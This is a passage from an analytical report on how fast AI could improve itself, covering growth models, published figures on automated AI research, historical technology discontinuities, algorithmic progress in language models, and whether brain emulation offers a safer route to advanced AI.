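If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains are. For example, if every round takes three months and each system's score is the square of its predecessor's, a score of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, and reaches 10<sup>16</sup> after a year, but it remains finite on every date.

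Generation times must also shrink fast enough. Suppose the first round takes three months, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on. The 31st round ends after about a year and the 1,674th after about two. The total time grows without limit, but only finitely many rounds fit before any fixed date. If each round is instead 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many fit into 30 months. Adding just one point to the score in each round would then produce an asymptote, with the score growing without limit as the 30-month mark approaches.

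Generation times in a real process could not keep getting shorter like this. Ord gives generation times of decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, months for better pretraining, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements. Post-training the same model repeatedly and training more efficiently could shorten the longer loops, though nobody knows by how much.

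Ord's result leaves plenty of room for dangerous speeds. Between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote lies a class of growth that the standard model leaves out. One equation that produces it is

dA/dt = k A log A

This could apply if each automated researcher became slightly more productive as it gained colleagues. A simpler example is a score that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. It rises about 310-fold in a year and keeps accelerating, but never reaches infinity. Ord considers this kind of growth much more likely than an asymptote.

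He finds it plausible that growth would go through several phases. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. Automation then shortens the generation time, and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until it levels off at a ceiling. The data, the hardware or the type of algorithm might set that ceiling, which could be far below the best intelligence that physics allows.

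Measurements of recent progress can't show where AI that improves AI will end up, because that depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how long each generation takes, which nobody has observed yet. Progress doesn't have to accelerate toward infinity to count as an explosion in the usual sense. If automation made research ten times faster and the speed stayed there, people would still face ten years' worth of progress at the old pace every year.

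### How much of the research AI does now

The leading companies publish some figures about their own use of AI. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI writes | From a few per cent to over 80% | January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | From about 1% to 26% | Early 2026 to August 2026 |
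| Lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merges per day | About 8-fold increase | 2024 to spring 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computation that goes to running coding models internally | 100-fold increase | Six months to July 2026 |

These numbers have risen fast, but none of them measures the pace of progress. More lines of code do not necessarily contain more good ideas, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, a point the company says it has not reached.

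Productivity estimates are lower and mostly come from the workers themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a figure of roughly 4-fold from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Even a real 4-fold gain in labour would have a limited effect if chips are scarce. With σ at 1 and computation making up two-thirds of the research input, total research effort would rise only about 1.6-fold.

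Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and their reasoning has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and so does research effort, which makes r equal to 1.
2. Tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points.
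3. To keep the pace steady without outside help, those 7 points must roughly triple research effort, which takes a gain of about 15% per point.

Based on the productivity that engineers report, the actual gain since coding agents appeared is estimated at about 9% per point. Seven such gains multiply research effort by only about 1.8. On these figures, AI speeds up research, but progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

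The loop falls only slightly short of sustaining itself. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would drop to about 8% and the loop would sustain itself. A 10-fold yearly improvement in algorithms, which a recent estimate suggests, would have the same effect if research effort still only tripled. But self-reported gains may be too high, in which case the loop is further from sustaining itself.

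In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists behind the calculation call it a very loose first draft. They see no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also think the gain per point has been rising. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but newer systems are probably approaching it.

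Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* is more sceptical. It expects AI to become about 95% reliable at many tasks that models once managed only 1–5% of the time, but it expects software projects to remain subject to largely the same constraints. This is consistent with merged code rising 8-fold while workers report smaller gains. The forecast would fit less well if companies began to discover new methods several times faster, but the published figures are too coarse to show whether this is happening.

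### Many improvements or one lucky idea

The kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects would raise efficiency in one step, whereas the loop would raise it through many smaller ones. What happens after a breakthrough still depends on r. Suppose AI already does all the research, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and someone finds an idea that makes the software 100 times more efficient overnight. The loop would have taken about 28 months to get that far, so everything that follows comes 28 months earlier. Efficiency now grows 2.5 times as fast, and an explosion begins. If the values of λ and β were swapped, the growth rate would instead fall to 40% of what it was.

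This assumes that the remaining ideas get harder in a regular way. A new principle might open up a series of easy improvements, as the first working version of a technology often does, and the growth model has no term for that.

The loop would also give more warning, at least to the people running it. It needs large clusters, and they could track its progress by the share of research AI does, the computation automated researchers use and the rate at which algorithms improve. A small team with a lucky idea might leave no such record. But companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders could miss the loop's early stages too. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report these indicators, and Ord suggests companies report their generation times.

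Automated researchers could make a breakthrough more likely by trying more ideas. Suppose human researchers have a 2% chance of finding some missing idea in a given year. With λ = 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers would amount to about 63 times the research effort, and the chance would rise to about 72%. But copies of one model may share blind spots, which would make the gain smaller.

The evidence on AI's own research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in judgement and execution. Chan and colleagues say that AI can, in some situations, predict better than experts which ideas will work.

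If automated researchers found a new principle of learning, they could develop it far more quickly than a human team. Byrnes's highest guess for the step to superintelligence is 30 person-years of research. A thousand automated researchers working at human speed could do that in 11 days, if the work divides well and the experiments are short.

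## How often progress has jumped, in other technologies and in AI

The growth model depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. The history of technology offers separate evidence, because some measures of progress have jumped far ahead of their trends. The rarer such jumps are, the stronger the argument needed to predict a sudden breakthrough in AI.

### How to size a jump

The size of a discontinuity is the gain above the old trend divided by the old yearly rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so it would be at 610 today on that trend. An invention that reaches 800 is 190 units above the trend, which makes it a 95-year discontinuity. This example comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts kept extending until 2020.

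The measured size of a jump depends on how people draw the earlier trend. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa 2020) uses suspension bridges as an example. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which put it about 130 years ahead of that linear trend. If the earlier trend is instead drawn as steady percentage growth, about 1.1% a year, the bridge was only about 54 years ahead.

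A sudden jump could astonish people at the time and still not count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' study. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the study would record no discontinuity if a measure stood still for a century and then suddenly reached the level the old trend had predicted.

### What AI Impacts found

The researchers asked for examples on social media, offered a bounty for good ones, and searched the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. This gave them about 90 suggestions, and they had not finished with about 50 of them when they described their methods. For the rest, they looked for measures with usable data, judged whether each trend was closer to a straight line or an exponential curve, and compared new points with it. They ended up with 38 trends:

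| | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 |
| Total number of jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Trends with at least one clear jump | 16 | 12 |
| Total number of clear jumps | 20 | 14 |

A jump is "clear" here if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was regular enough to make the new point a real surprise. One invention can break several trends at once, and ten events caused all 14 of the clear jumps of at least 100 years:

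| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 |
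| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

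Nuclear weapons were the biggest jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other ways of estimating the earlier trend still give over 3,000 years. AI Impacts attributes the jump less to the chain reaction than to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

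Nuclear weapons did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars and excluding most of the cost of the factories, while ordinary TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough, since a conventional bomb contains more than TNT. Developing the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Nuclear weapons are therefore a good precedent for a new principle having enormous effects, but a poor one for a small team making the breakthrough.

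The superconductor is closer to what Byrnes has in mind. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The highest temperature at which any of them worked had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists thought theory ruled out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two physicists at an IBM laboratory near Zurich found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, 26 years ahead of the trend. The next year a different team overtook them with a related ceramic that worked above 90 kelvin. Specialists had less than a year's warning of this larger jump.

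The *Great Eastern* shows that a large jump can matter very little. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, ran at a loss for years, and by many measures had no larger successor for about four decades. Its place in the table also depends on the baseline. The figure of 400 years assumes that ships grew exponentially, but British warships had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, much like the growth model with a vertical asymptote. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

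### What the jumps had in common

Single features of a product jumped far more often than its overall performance. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as features, such as the size of a ship, and 11 of them jumped by at least 100 years. Six other trends roughly measured how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, and none of them jumped that far. Six trends is a small sample, but the result fits Christiano's argument that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. People work hard to make a product better at its main job, so they leave fewer large gains to find. The Paris Gun, by contrast, set its altitude record because the German army wanted to frighten Paris from 75 miles away and was willing to give up accuracy and destructive power.

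Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after 1987, about 14 times as fast as before. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, the first jump could matter less than the faster progress that follows it.

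It is less clear whether new ideas cause more jumps than steady engineering does, which Grace lists as an open question. Of the jumps, only nuclear weapons and the superconductor followed closely from a major advance in basic science. She guesses that the twentieth century had about 70 advances of comparable importance. Most of them gave people no new ability immediately. Penicillin did, but it caused no jump in any of the syphilis trends she examined.

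The study can't show how often technologies jump in general, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They found a clear 100-year jump in 32% of these trends and treat that figure as something like an upper bound, though some trends may have contained more jumps than they found, since they examined only part of the history. On average, a trend had a clear 100-year jump about once in a thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in the next two decades would be about 2%. But these rare jumps contributed about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

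Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither jumped by as much as ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point in 2008 only four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and made deep learning famous, was only a few years ahead, but the contest had been running for just two years, which is barely long enough to establish a trend.

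### Algorithms before language models

Algorithms are a closer comparison for an AI breakthrough than ships or bridges. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined fields including chess, Go, physics simulation and factoring large numbers. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware did. Most improvements were small, and together they formed a fairly smooth curve. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence". The Go data end before AlphaGo Zero.

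Some fields improved much more than others. Over 30 years, hardware for simulating many bodies that attract one another improved 10<sup>7</sup>-fold and software 10<sup>10</sup>-fold, according to Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that 30–43% of them outpaced hardware on moderately large problems, while many others hardly improved.

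*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) mentions that survey and describes an experiment with programs that solve logic puzzles. Researchers ran programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, and the two combinations solved about the same number of problems. So a better algorithm can make an old, slow computer far more useful, as Byrnes expects a new learning method to do, but this improvement took about two decades.

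### Measuring progress in language models

Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much of the progress in language models came from better algorithms. They began with a known formula for a model's average error in predicting text, known as its loss:

loss = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. A and B depend on the test, and the exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as parameters or text increase. To account for progress in algorithms, the researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow by a fixed percentage each year, which treats newer models as if they were larger and trained on more text than they were. They fitted the formula to about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023.

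The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain comes from extending a similar trend over nine years, and no comparison in the data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Over so long a period, the estimate depends heavily on the halving time. Nine years of progress would give a gain of about 190-fold if the halving time were 14.3 months, and about 17 million-fold if it were 4.5 months.

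Larger training runs contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms did, accounting for 60–95% of it by one method of dividing the credit. The transformer, the most important idea in modern AI, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46. At one halving every 8.4 months, a 7-fold reduction equals about two years of progress and a 46-fold reduction less than four, both well short of a 10-year discontinuity.

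The method could easily hide a jump, though, because the formula assumes that algorithms improve by the same percentage every year. Ho and colleagues also warn that it is unreliable for short periods or single innovations.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models instead of comparing published ones, and found a much larger advantage for the transformer. They compared small transformers, with at most 29 million parameters, with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

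The gap widens because the two kinds of network improve at different rates. Once an unavoidable minimum has been subtracted, the loss of each falls roughly as a power of computation, C:

loss above the minimum = a C<sup>−x</sup>

If x is larger for the transformer (x<sub>T</sub>) than for the LSTM (x<sub>L</sub>), its advantage is proportional to

C<sup>(x<sub>T</sub>/x<sub>L</sub>) − 1</sup>

This means that every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the advantage by the same amount. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023:

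| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between parameters and training text | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements they included | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. The gain from rebalancing also depends on scale, because developers had been following a rule that made models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and the waste increased as training runs grew.

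At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, these improvements together may give only about a 20-fold gain. The total gain therefore grew about 2.3-fold, on average, with every tenfold increase in computation. Ten years of better chips, at the pace of Moore's law, give about a 32-fold gain, so anyone training very small models would have gained less from a decade of new algorithms than from a decade of new hardware.

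This would also explain why Ho and colleagues found a smaller effect. They gave the transformer a nearly fixed advantage and attributed further gains to the passage of time. Since training runs grew every year, an advantage that grows with computation would look like steady yearly progress. Gundlach and colleagues add that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger transformers that all include the same twofold improvement. Their algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

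Whether the transformer was a discontinuity also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues put its efficiency advantage at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. That is a little over four years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. But if all other improvements added up to tenfold over 11 years, a generous estimate given these figures, a 77-fold gain equals about 21 years of progress. By that slower baseline, AI has already had one substantial jump in algorithmic efficiency.

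These figures are uncertain because the estimates for 2023 extend the curves far beyond the experiments, and small errors in the exponents would change them a lot. Researchers have also spent much less effort working out how best to train large LSTMs, so some of the gap may come from poor settings. The experiments did not include better training data.

A small laboratory would gain little from an idea that needs scale, and could easily overlook it. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than existing ones in small tests and better in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues express an extreme version of this as

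capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 10,000 overnight changes nothing, because T is still 100. But when T reaches 1,000, capability rises to 1 million, whereas the old algorithms would have given 100,000.

They offer another explanation of this history that is more favourable to Byrnes. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they kept building larger computers. If computation had stayed scarce, they might have looked for methods that work well at small scale, and perhaps found them. If this explanation is right, the record reflects where people searched, and it is weaker evidence against a powerful method that runs on a single graphics card.

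### The step to reasoning models

The most recent candidate for a jump is the arrival of reasoning models such as o1. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though the models cost much more to run. At a threefold gain a year, that equals about two years of progress in algorithms. It equals less than a year of growth in effective compute, which increases about 13.5-fold a year.

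The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a more direct measurement. Epoch AI's 2026 note on GPT-4's lead shows the best score rising from 125.8 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or about 3.4 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 135.9. At the earlier rate, that 5.9-point gain would have taken about 1.75 years instead of three months, so o1-preview was about 1.5 years ahead of the trend.

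But the old rate comes from only two points, and the first is GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead of its rivals. A trend that starts there looks flat. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI uses many more models and estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The earlier rate would then have been about 8 points a year. The choice makes a large difference to the result:

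| Baseline | Points a year | o1-preview's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to the best model of June 2024 | 3.4 | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI's estimate before April 2024 | 8 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's estimate after April 2024 | 15 | 2 months |

The last row relies on hindsight, because the faster rate includes the reasoning models themselves. The first row is very sensitive to error. If the June 2024 score were one point higher, the lead would shrink to about 11 months, and if it were one point lower, the lead would grow to nearly two and a half years.

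All these calculations also assume that every index point represents the same amount of progress. If a model's usefulness doubled with every 5 points, and people had expected usefulness to rise in a straight line, the first baseline would put o1-preview 3.3 years ahead. If each point were instead worth 10% less than the one before, the lead would be about 10 months. We can't tell from the index which is right, because test scores don't measure how much a point is worth to anyone.

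None of these choices brings the step close to ten years. The step does resemble Grace's cases in another way, because the pace of progress changed at around the same time. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The lasting change was in the speed of progress, which a forecaster looking only for a break in the trend might have missed.

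### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Progress can look much more sudden on a single benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best model scored 0.50% on this set of unfamiliar games when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard software. The Epoch index kept its usual pace over that time, which works out to about 7 points.

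Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the tasks are too hard, rise quickly once models can do some of them, and flatten out near 100%. One way to straighten the curve is to convert scores to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds rose about 86-fold in the four months before that and about 4-fold in the following six weeks, or roughly threefold a month in both periods. That is extremely fast, but there is no sign of a break in the trend between the first model and the last. Under AI Impacts' rules, progress in the benchmark's first months could not have counted as a jump anyway, because a new test has no earlier trend to compare with.

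Strict pass marks make the curve steeper. Suppose a task has 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the error rate per step halves every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% |

The success rate triples in the third year, even though nothing unusual happens that year. If the test gave credit for each correct step, the score would rise from 80% to just under 99% over the whole period, with no apparent jump. METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem by combining tasks of many lengths.

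Grace found the same effect in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record liners of 1909, but it could not fly across an ocean. Over the next 16 years aeroplanes improved in both speed and range. This improvement did not affect the record until 1919, when an aeroplane finally had the range to fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so nonstop and crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

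Missiles had to produce an even sharper jump in speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can travel far only if it starts very fast. Grace calculates that a missile needs about 7,000 knots to make the shortest Atlantic crossing, whereas the fastest aeroplane in AI Impacts' record had managed 288.

A steady improvement in an underlying ability can have sudden effects on the world, so such jumps are not just artefacts of measurement. An aeroplane that could fly only halfway across the ocean was no use to passengers or generals who wanted to cross it. Similarly, a company may have no use for an AI agent that finishes 36% of its tasks but may replace a whole department with one that finishes 99%. But anyone who knew the level of ability required and followed the underlying trend could have predicted the change, and Grace thinks this was possible for the missile.

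### Predicting an event without precedent

AI Impacts' study can help estimate how often one invention gets far ahead of a trend. It can't show what would happen if the invention then took over the research, since none of the inventions it covers could do that.

Years of progress are also an awkward unit for AI. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years, a limit that is sensible for ships and buildings but too high for AI. If a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities had appeared in place of GPT-4 in March 2023, it would have been 41 points better. At 15 points a year, that is less than three years of progress, so the study would not have counted it, even though the world would have had to absorb several years' worth of new AI systems at once. The rarity of 100-year jumps is therefore not very reassuring, because in a field that moves this quickly, a jump of two or three years could be enough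 to cause serious trouble. Nobody has measured how common jumps of that size are across technologies.

The smoothness of recent progress is weaker evidence against a breakthrough than it appears. The Epoch index follows the best models, almost all of which belong to the same family. The new kind of AI that Byrnes expects would score far below them at first, and would not affect the index until it overtook them. Similarly, progress in Atlantic crossings still looked smooth in 1918, when the chart included only ships, a year before the first airplane crossed.

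The aeroplanes of 1918 were public knowledge, though, and the *Daily Mail* had already offered a large prize for the first crossing. People could watch the range of aircraft grow and estimate when it would reach 1,600 miles. To get similar warning of a new learning method, forecasters would have to track methods that still perform much worse than language models, and measure how fast they are improving at the same amount of computation. They could do this only for methods whose developers publish their results.

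## Whether brain emulation would be a safer route

An accurate emulation of a decent person would start with that person's motives, an advantage no other machine route offers. Some researchers have therefore hoped that emulation would come before AI built from scratch, while others think that working towards it increases the risk. The table compares emulation with the other routes, using rough judgements for the warning times.

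| Route | Visible milestones | Likely warning | Who could do it unnoticed | Human motives | Inspecting and changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI, current methods | Test scores, new models, data centres | Months to years | A large company, for some months | Imitated from text, then altered by training | Easy to read and retrain, hard to understand |
| De novo AI, new learning method | Few before it works | Two years at most, perhaps days | A small team | Only if designers build them in | Unknown |
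| Neuromorphic AI | Advances in brain research, with no clear last step | Uncertain, perhaps little | A company or laboratory | Probably partial or absent | Hard, because the design is messy |
| Whole brain emulation | Emulated worms, flies and mice | A decade or more, or about a year if AI does the research | Almost nobody | Yes, if the copy is accurate | Easy to test and copy, risky to edit |
| Enhanced people | Births and childhoods | About 20 years | A project that hid the children | Yes | Ordinary psychology, no copies or resets |

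Outsiders can track the progress of AI built with current methods through published test scores and data centre construction. This gives them only limited warning, because companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. These models acquire human attitudes and motives indirectly, by imitating text. Developers can read and alter every parameter, but they can't explain what most of them do.

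The entries for a new learning method follow Byrnes, who expects few outward signs, a small team, and a last step to superintelligence that takes at most two years. The system would pursue whatever goals its programmers gave it, deliberately or by mistake. Nobody knows how easy it would be to inspect because it has not been designed yet.

Neuromorphic AI shares its early milestones with emulation, but its builders could stop studying the brain as soon as the principles they had borrowed worked. Outsiders could therefore learn little from a map of a mouse brain about how close those builders were to succeeding. Borrowing the brain's learning method also wouldn't make an AI compassionate.

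Emulation has the clearest sequence of steps, since researchers would emulate small animals before people, and scanning a human brain would need thousands of microscopes. Researchers could interview an emulation, test it as a psychiatrist tests a patient, and inspect any of its synapses. Changing it safely would be harder, because the brain did not evolve to be easy to modify. Enhanced people would have human motives too, but nobody could copy them or restore an earlier version of them. The table leaves out implants and better organisations because any large gain from them would come mostly from the AI they used.

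### Trusted people working on AI safety

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Shulman, Salamon treats emulation as a means of creating safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). Emulated researchers could design AGI faster than people can, so a world with emulations would not last long in that form. She thinks the outcome would probably still be better than without emulations. Most goals, if pursued by a very capable machine, would lead to changes that people could not survive, whereas emulations would at least begin with human goals. She admits that human goals have drawbacks too, which she illustrated with a picture of marching soldiers.

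Her main argument is that emulation could give the leading project more time to work on safety. Developers in a race are tempted to sacrifice safety for speed, and a lead lets them be careful. The United States, for example, had the nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If a project with a four-year lead ran its researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to work on safety before a rival caught up. Running them that fast would require a great deal of spare hardware. At five times human speed, the maximum in the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, they would have only 20 years.

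Salamon also expects emulations to be more predictable than AI. Managers could repeatedly test and restore an emulation, as Shulman described, to learn how the person would act, then give copies carefully chosen roles. She compares this to the Panopticon, a prison design that lets a guard watch any inmate at any time, and accepts that moral objections might rule out the practice.

Some benefits would remain without such control. Emulated people might live indefinitely, so they may care more about the distant future. They would also speed up along with computers, so computers would never seem to get faster from their perspective, and they would have more time to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

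Eth adds that emulations could help teach AI human values. Some proposed methods rely on people's feedback, and fast emulations could supply more of it. Others would connect a brain to an AI that carries out the brain's wishes, which should be easier with a virtual brain than with a living one. He expects a public debate about whom to copy first, and thinks it would favour people of good character. He argues that if a team of such people couldn't build safe AI, ordinary researchers would be even less likely to succeed.

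### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom's main objection, as Eth presents it, is that emulation would only postpone the most dangerous step, which is building de novo AI. De novo AI would eventually be more powerful than emulations, so somebody would build it anyway, and the world would go through two risky transitions. If de novo AI came first and went well, emulation could follow without adding much risk.

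Eth replies that the first transition would be fairly mild, because the world already has billions of human-level minds, none of which has taken over, and because he expects emulations to improve themselves only slowly. But people disagree with one another, whereas Shulman worried about millions of obedient copies with one owner, which weakens the comparison.

Whether emulation first is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the second risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to de novo AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that the transition to emulation carries 5%. If p is the risk left in the second transition, emulation first is better only if

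5% + 95% × p < 20%

This requires p to be below about 15.8%, so the emulations would have to cut the original risk by about a fifth.

They could hardly do that if the copying had damaged their minds. Eth thinks small errors would be tolerable because brains withstand minor disturbances. According to the memo, this is true of moment-to-moment signalling, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. But the rules by which synapses change seem more delicate. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, lack of sleep impairs memory, and a change of one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Slightly wrong rules could therefore affect an emulation the way a long course of a drug affects a person, and a project in a hurry might put the copy to work before anyone noticed.

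Making an emulation much more intelligent would be a bigger intervention than any drug. Salamon also warns that edited brains could soon become inhuman. Competition might have a similar effect, because engineers could learn to produce job skills without the human traits that normally come with them. In the economy Hanson predicts, owners would choose which workers to copy based on profit rather than kindness. Eth points out that Hanson expects these workers to be patient, careful and law-abiding, which would help with AI safety, but firms under competitive pressure might also treat safety as optional.

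Owners could abuse the copies as well, for example by resetting them to keep them loyal. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) names two dangers that AI development should avoid, which are creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. An accurate copy of a person has a stronger claim to consideration than any other software. Testing and resetting that copy thousands of times might reduce the danger to humanity, but it would clearly be mistreatment if the copy can suffer.

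### Eth's three-way comparison

Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three machine routes, and Eth agrees. Eth plots safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. On this curve, de novo AI is the least brain-like and has middling safety. Safety falls as designs become more brain-like, because they also become messier and harder to give chosen values. It rises steeply only once the copy is close enough to the brain to include human values, which makes emulation the safest of the three.

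Eth and Bostrom disagree about which route should come first. Eth reads Bostrom as at first undecided between emulation and de novo AI, then implying that he would prefer de novo AI, partly because a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Eth prefers emulation, but only if its supporters can speed it up relative to neuromorphic AI.

That condition matters a lot. In the example above, if the push for emulation has a 25% chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead, and neuromorphic AI carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, that possibility alone adds 10 percentage points to the total risk. To compensate, emulations would have to reduce the risk of the second transition from 20% to below 9%.

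Eth proposes to meet the condition with nanoscale neural probes, hypothetical devices small enough to record chemical signals throughout a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely to succeed without them, whereas neuromorphic AI might need only general principles. The probes would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with de novo AI, but he expects them to change that order less often, because the gap between emulation and neuromorphic AI is probably smaller. For example, a relative gain of three years would let emulation overtake neuromorphic AI if it were two years behind, but would not let neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AI if it were ten years behind.

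The weak point is the assumption that neuromorphic AI would benefit less. Its builders might not need every detail, but anyone looking for the brain's learning rules would find recordings of synapses during learning very useful. The paper also dates from 2017, before large language models, when Eth called it a Herculean task to specify values such as fairness to a machine. As the memo points out, language models have since learned a great deal about human values from text, although getting a machine to act on them reliably is a separate problem.

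### Research that stops partway

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a finished emulation would probably be worth its risks, but its argument concerns the years before then. Some of the brain's mechanisms are much easier to study than others, so researchers would understand many of them long before they could copy a person. The resulting models, which the post calls partial brain emulations, might be as limited as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. If such models were powerful, AI companies would use them.

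According to the post, even a careful project probably couldn't prevent this. Secrecy is hard to maintain over many years and among many specialists. Leaving out the learning rules would keep the most dangerous knowledge out of reach, but the copy would then stay accurate for perhaps a minute, which makes it about as useful as a language model. Filling gaps in the biology with machine learning would tend to make the copy more capable without making it more human. This last objection applies most to models trained to do a task well, such as the fly vision network that learned to detect motion. It applies less to Schons's plan, which would train AI to match recordings of real neurons.

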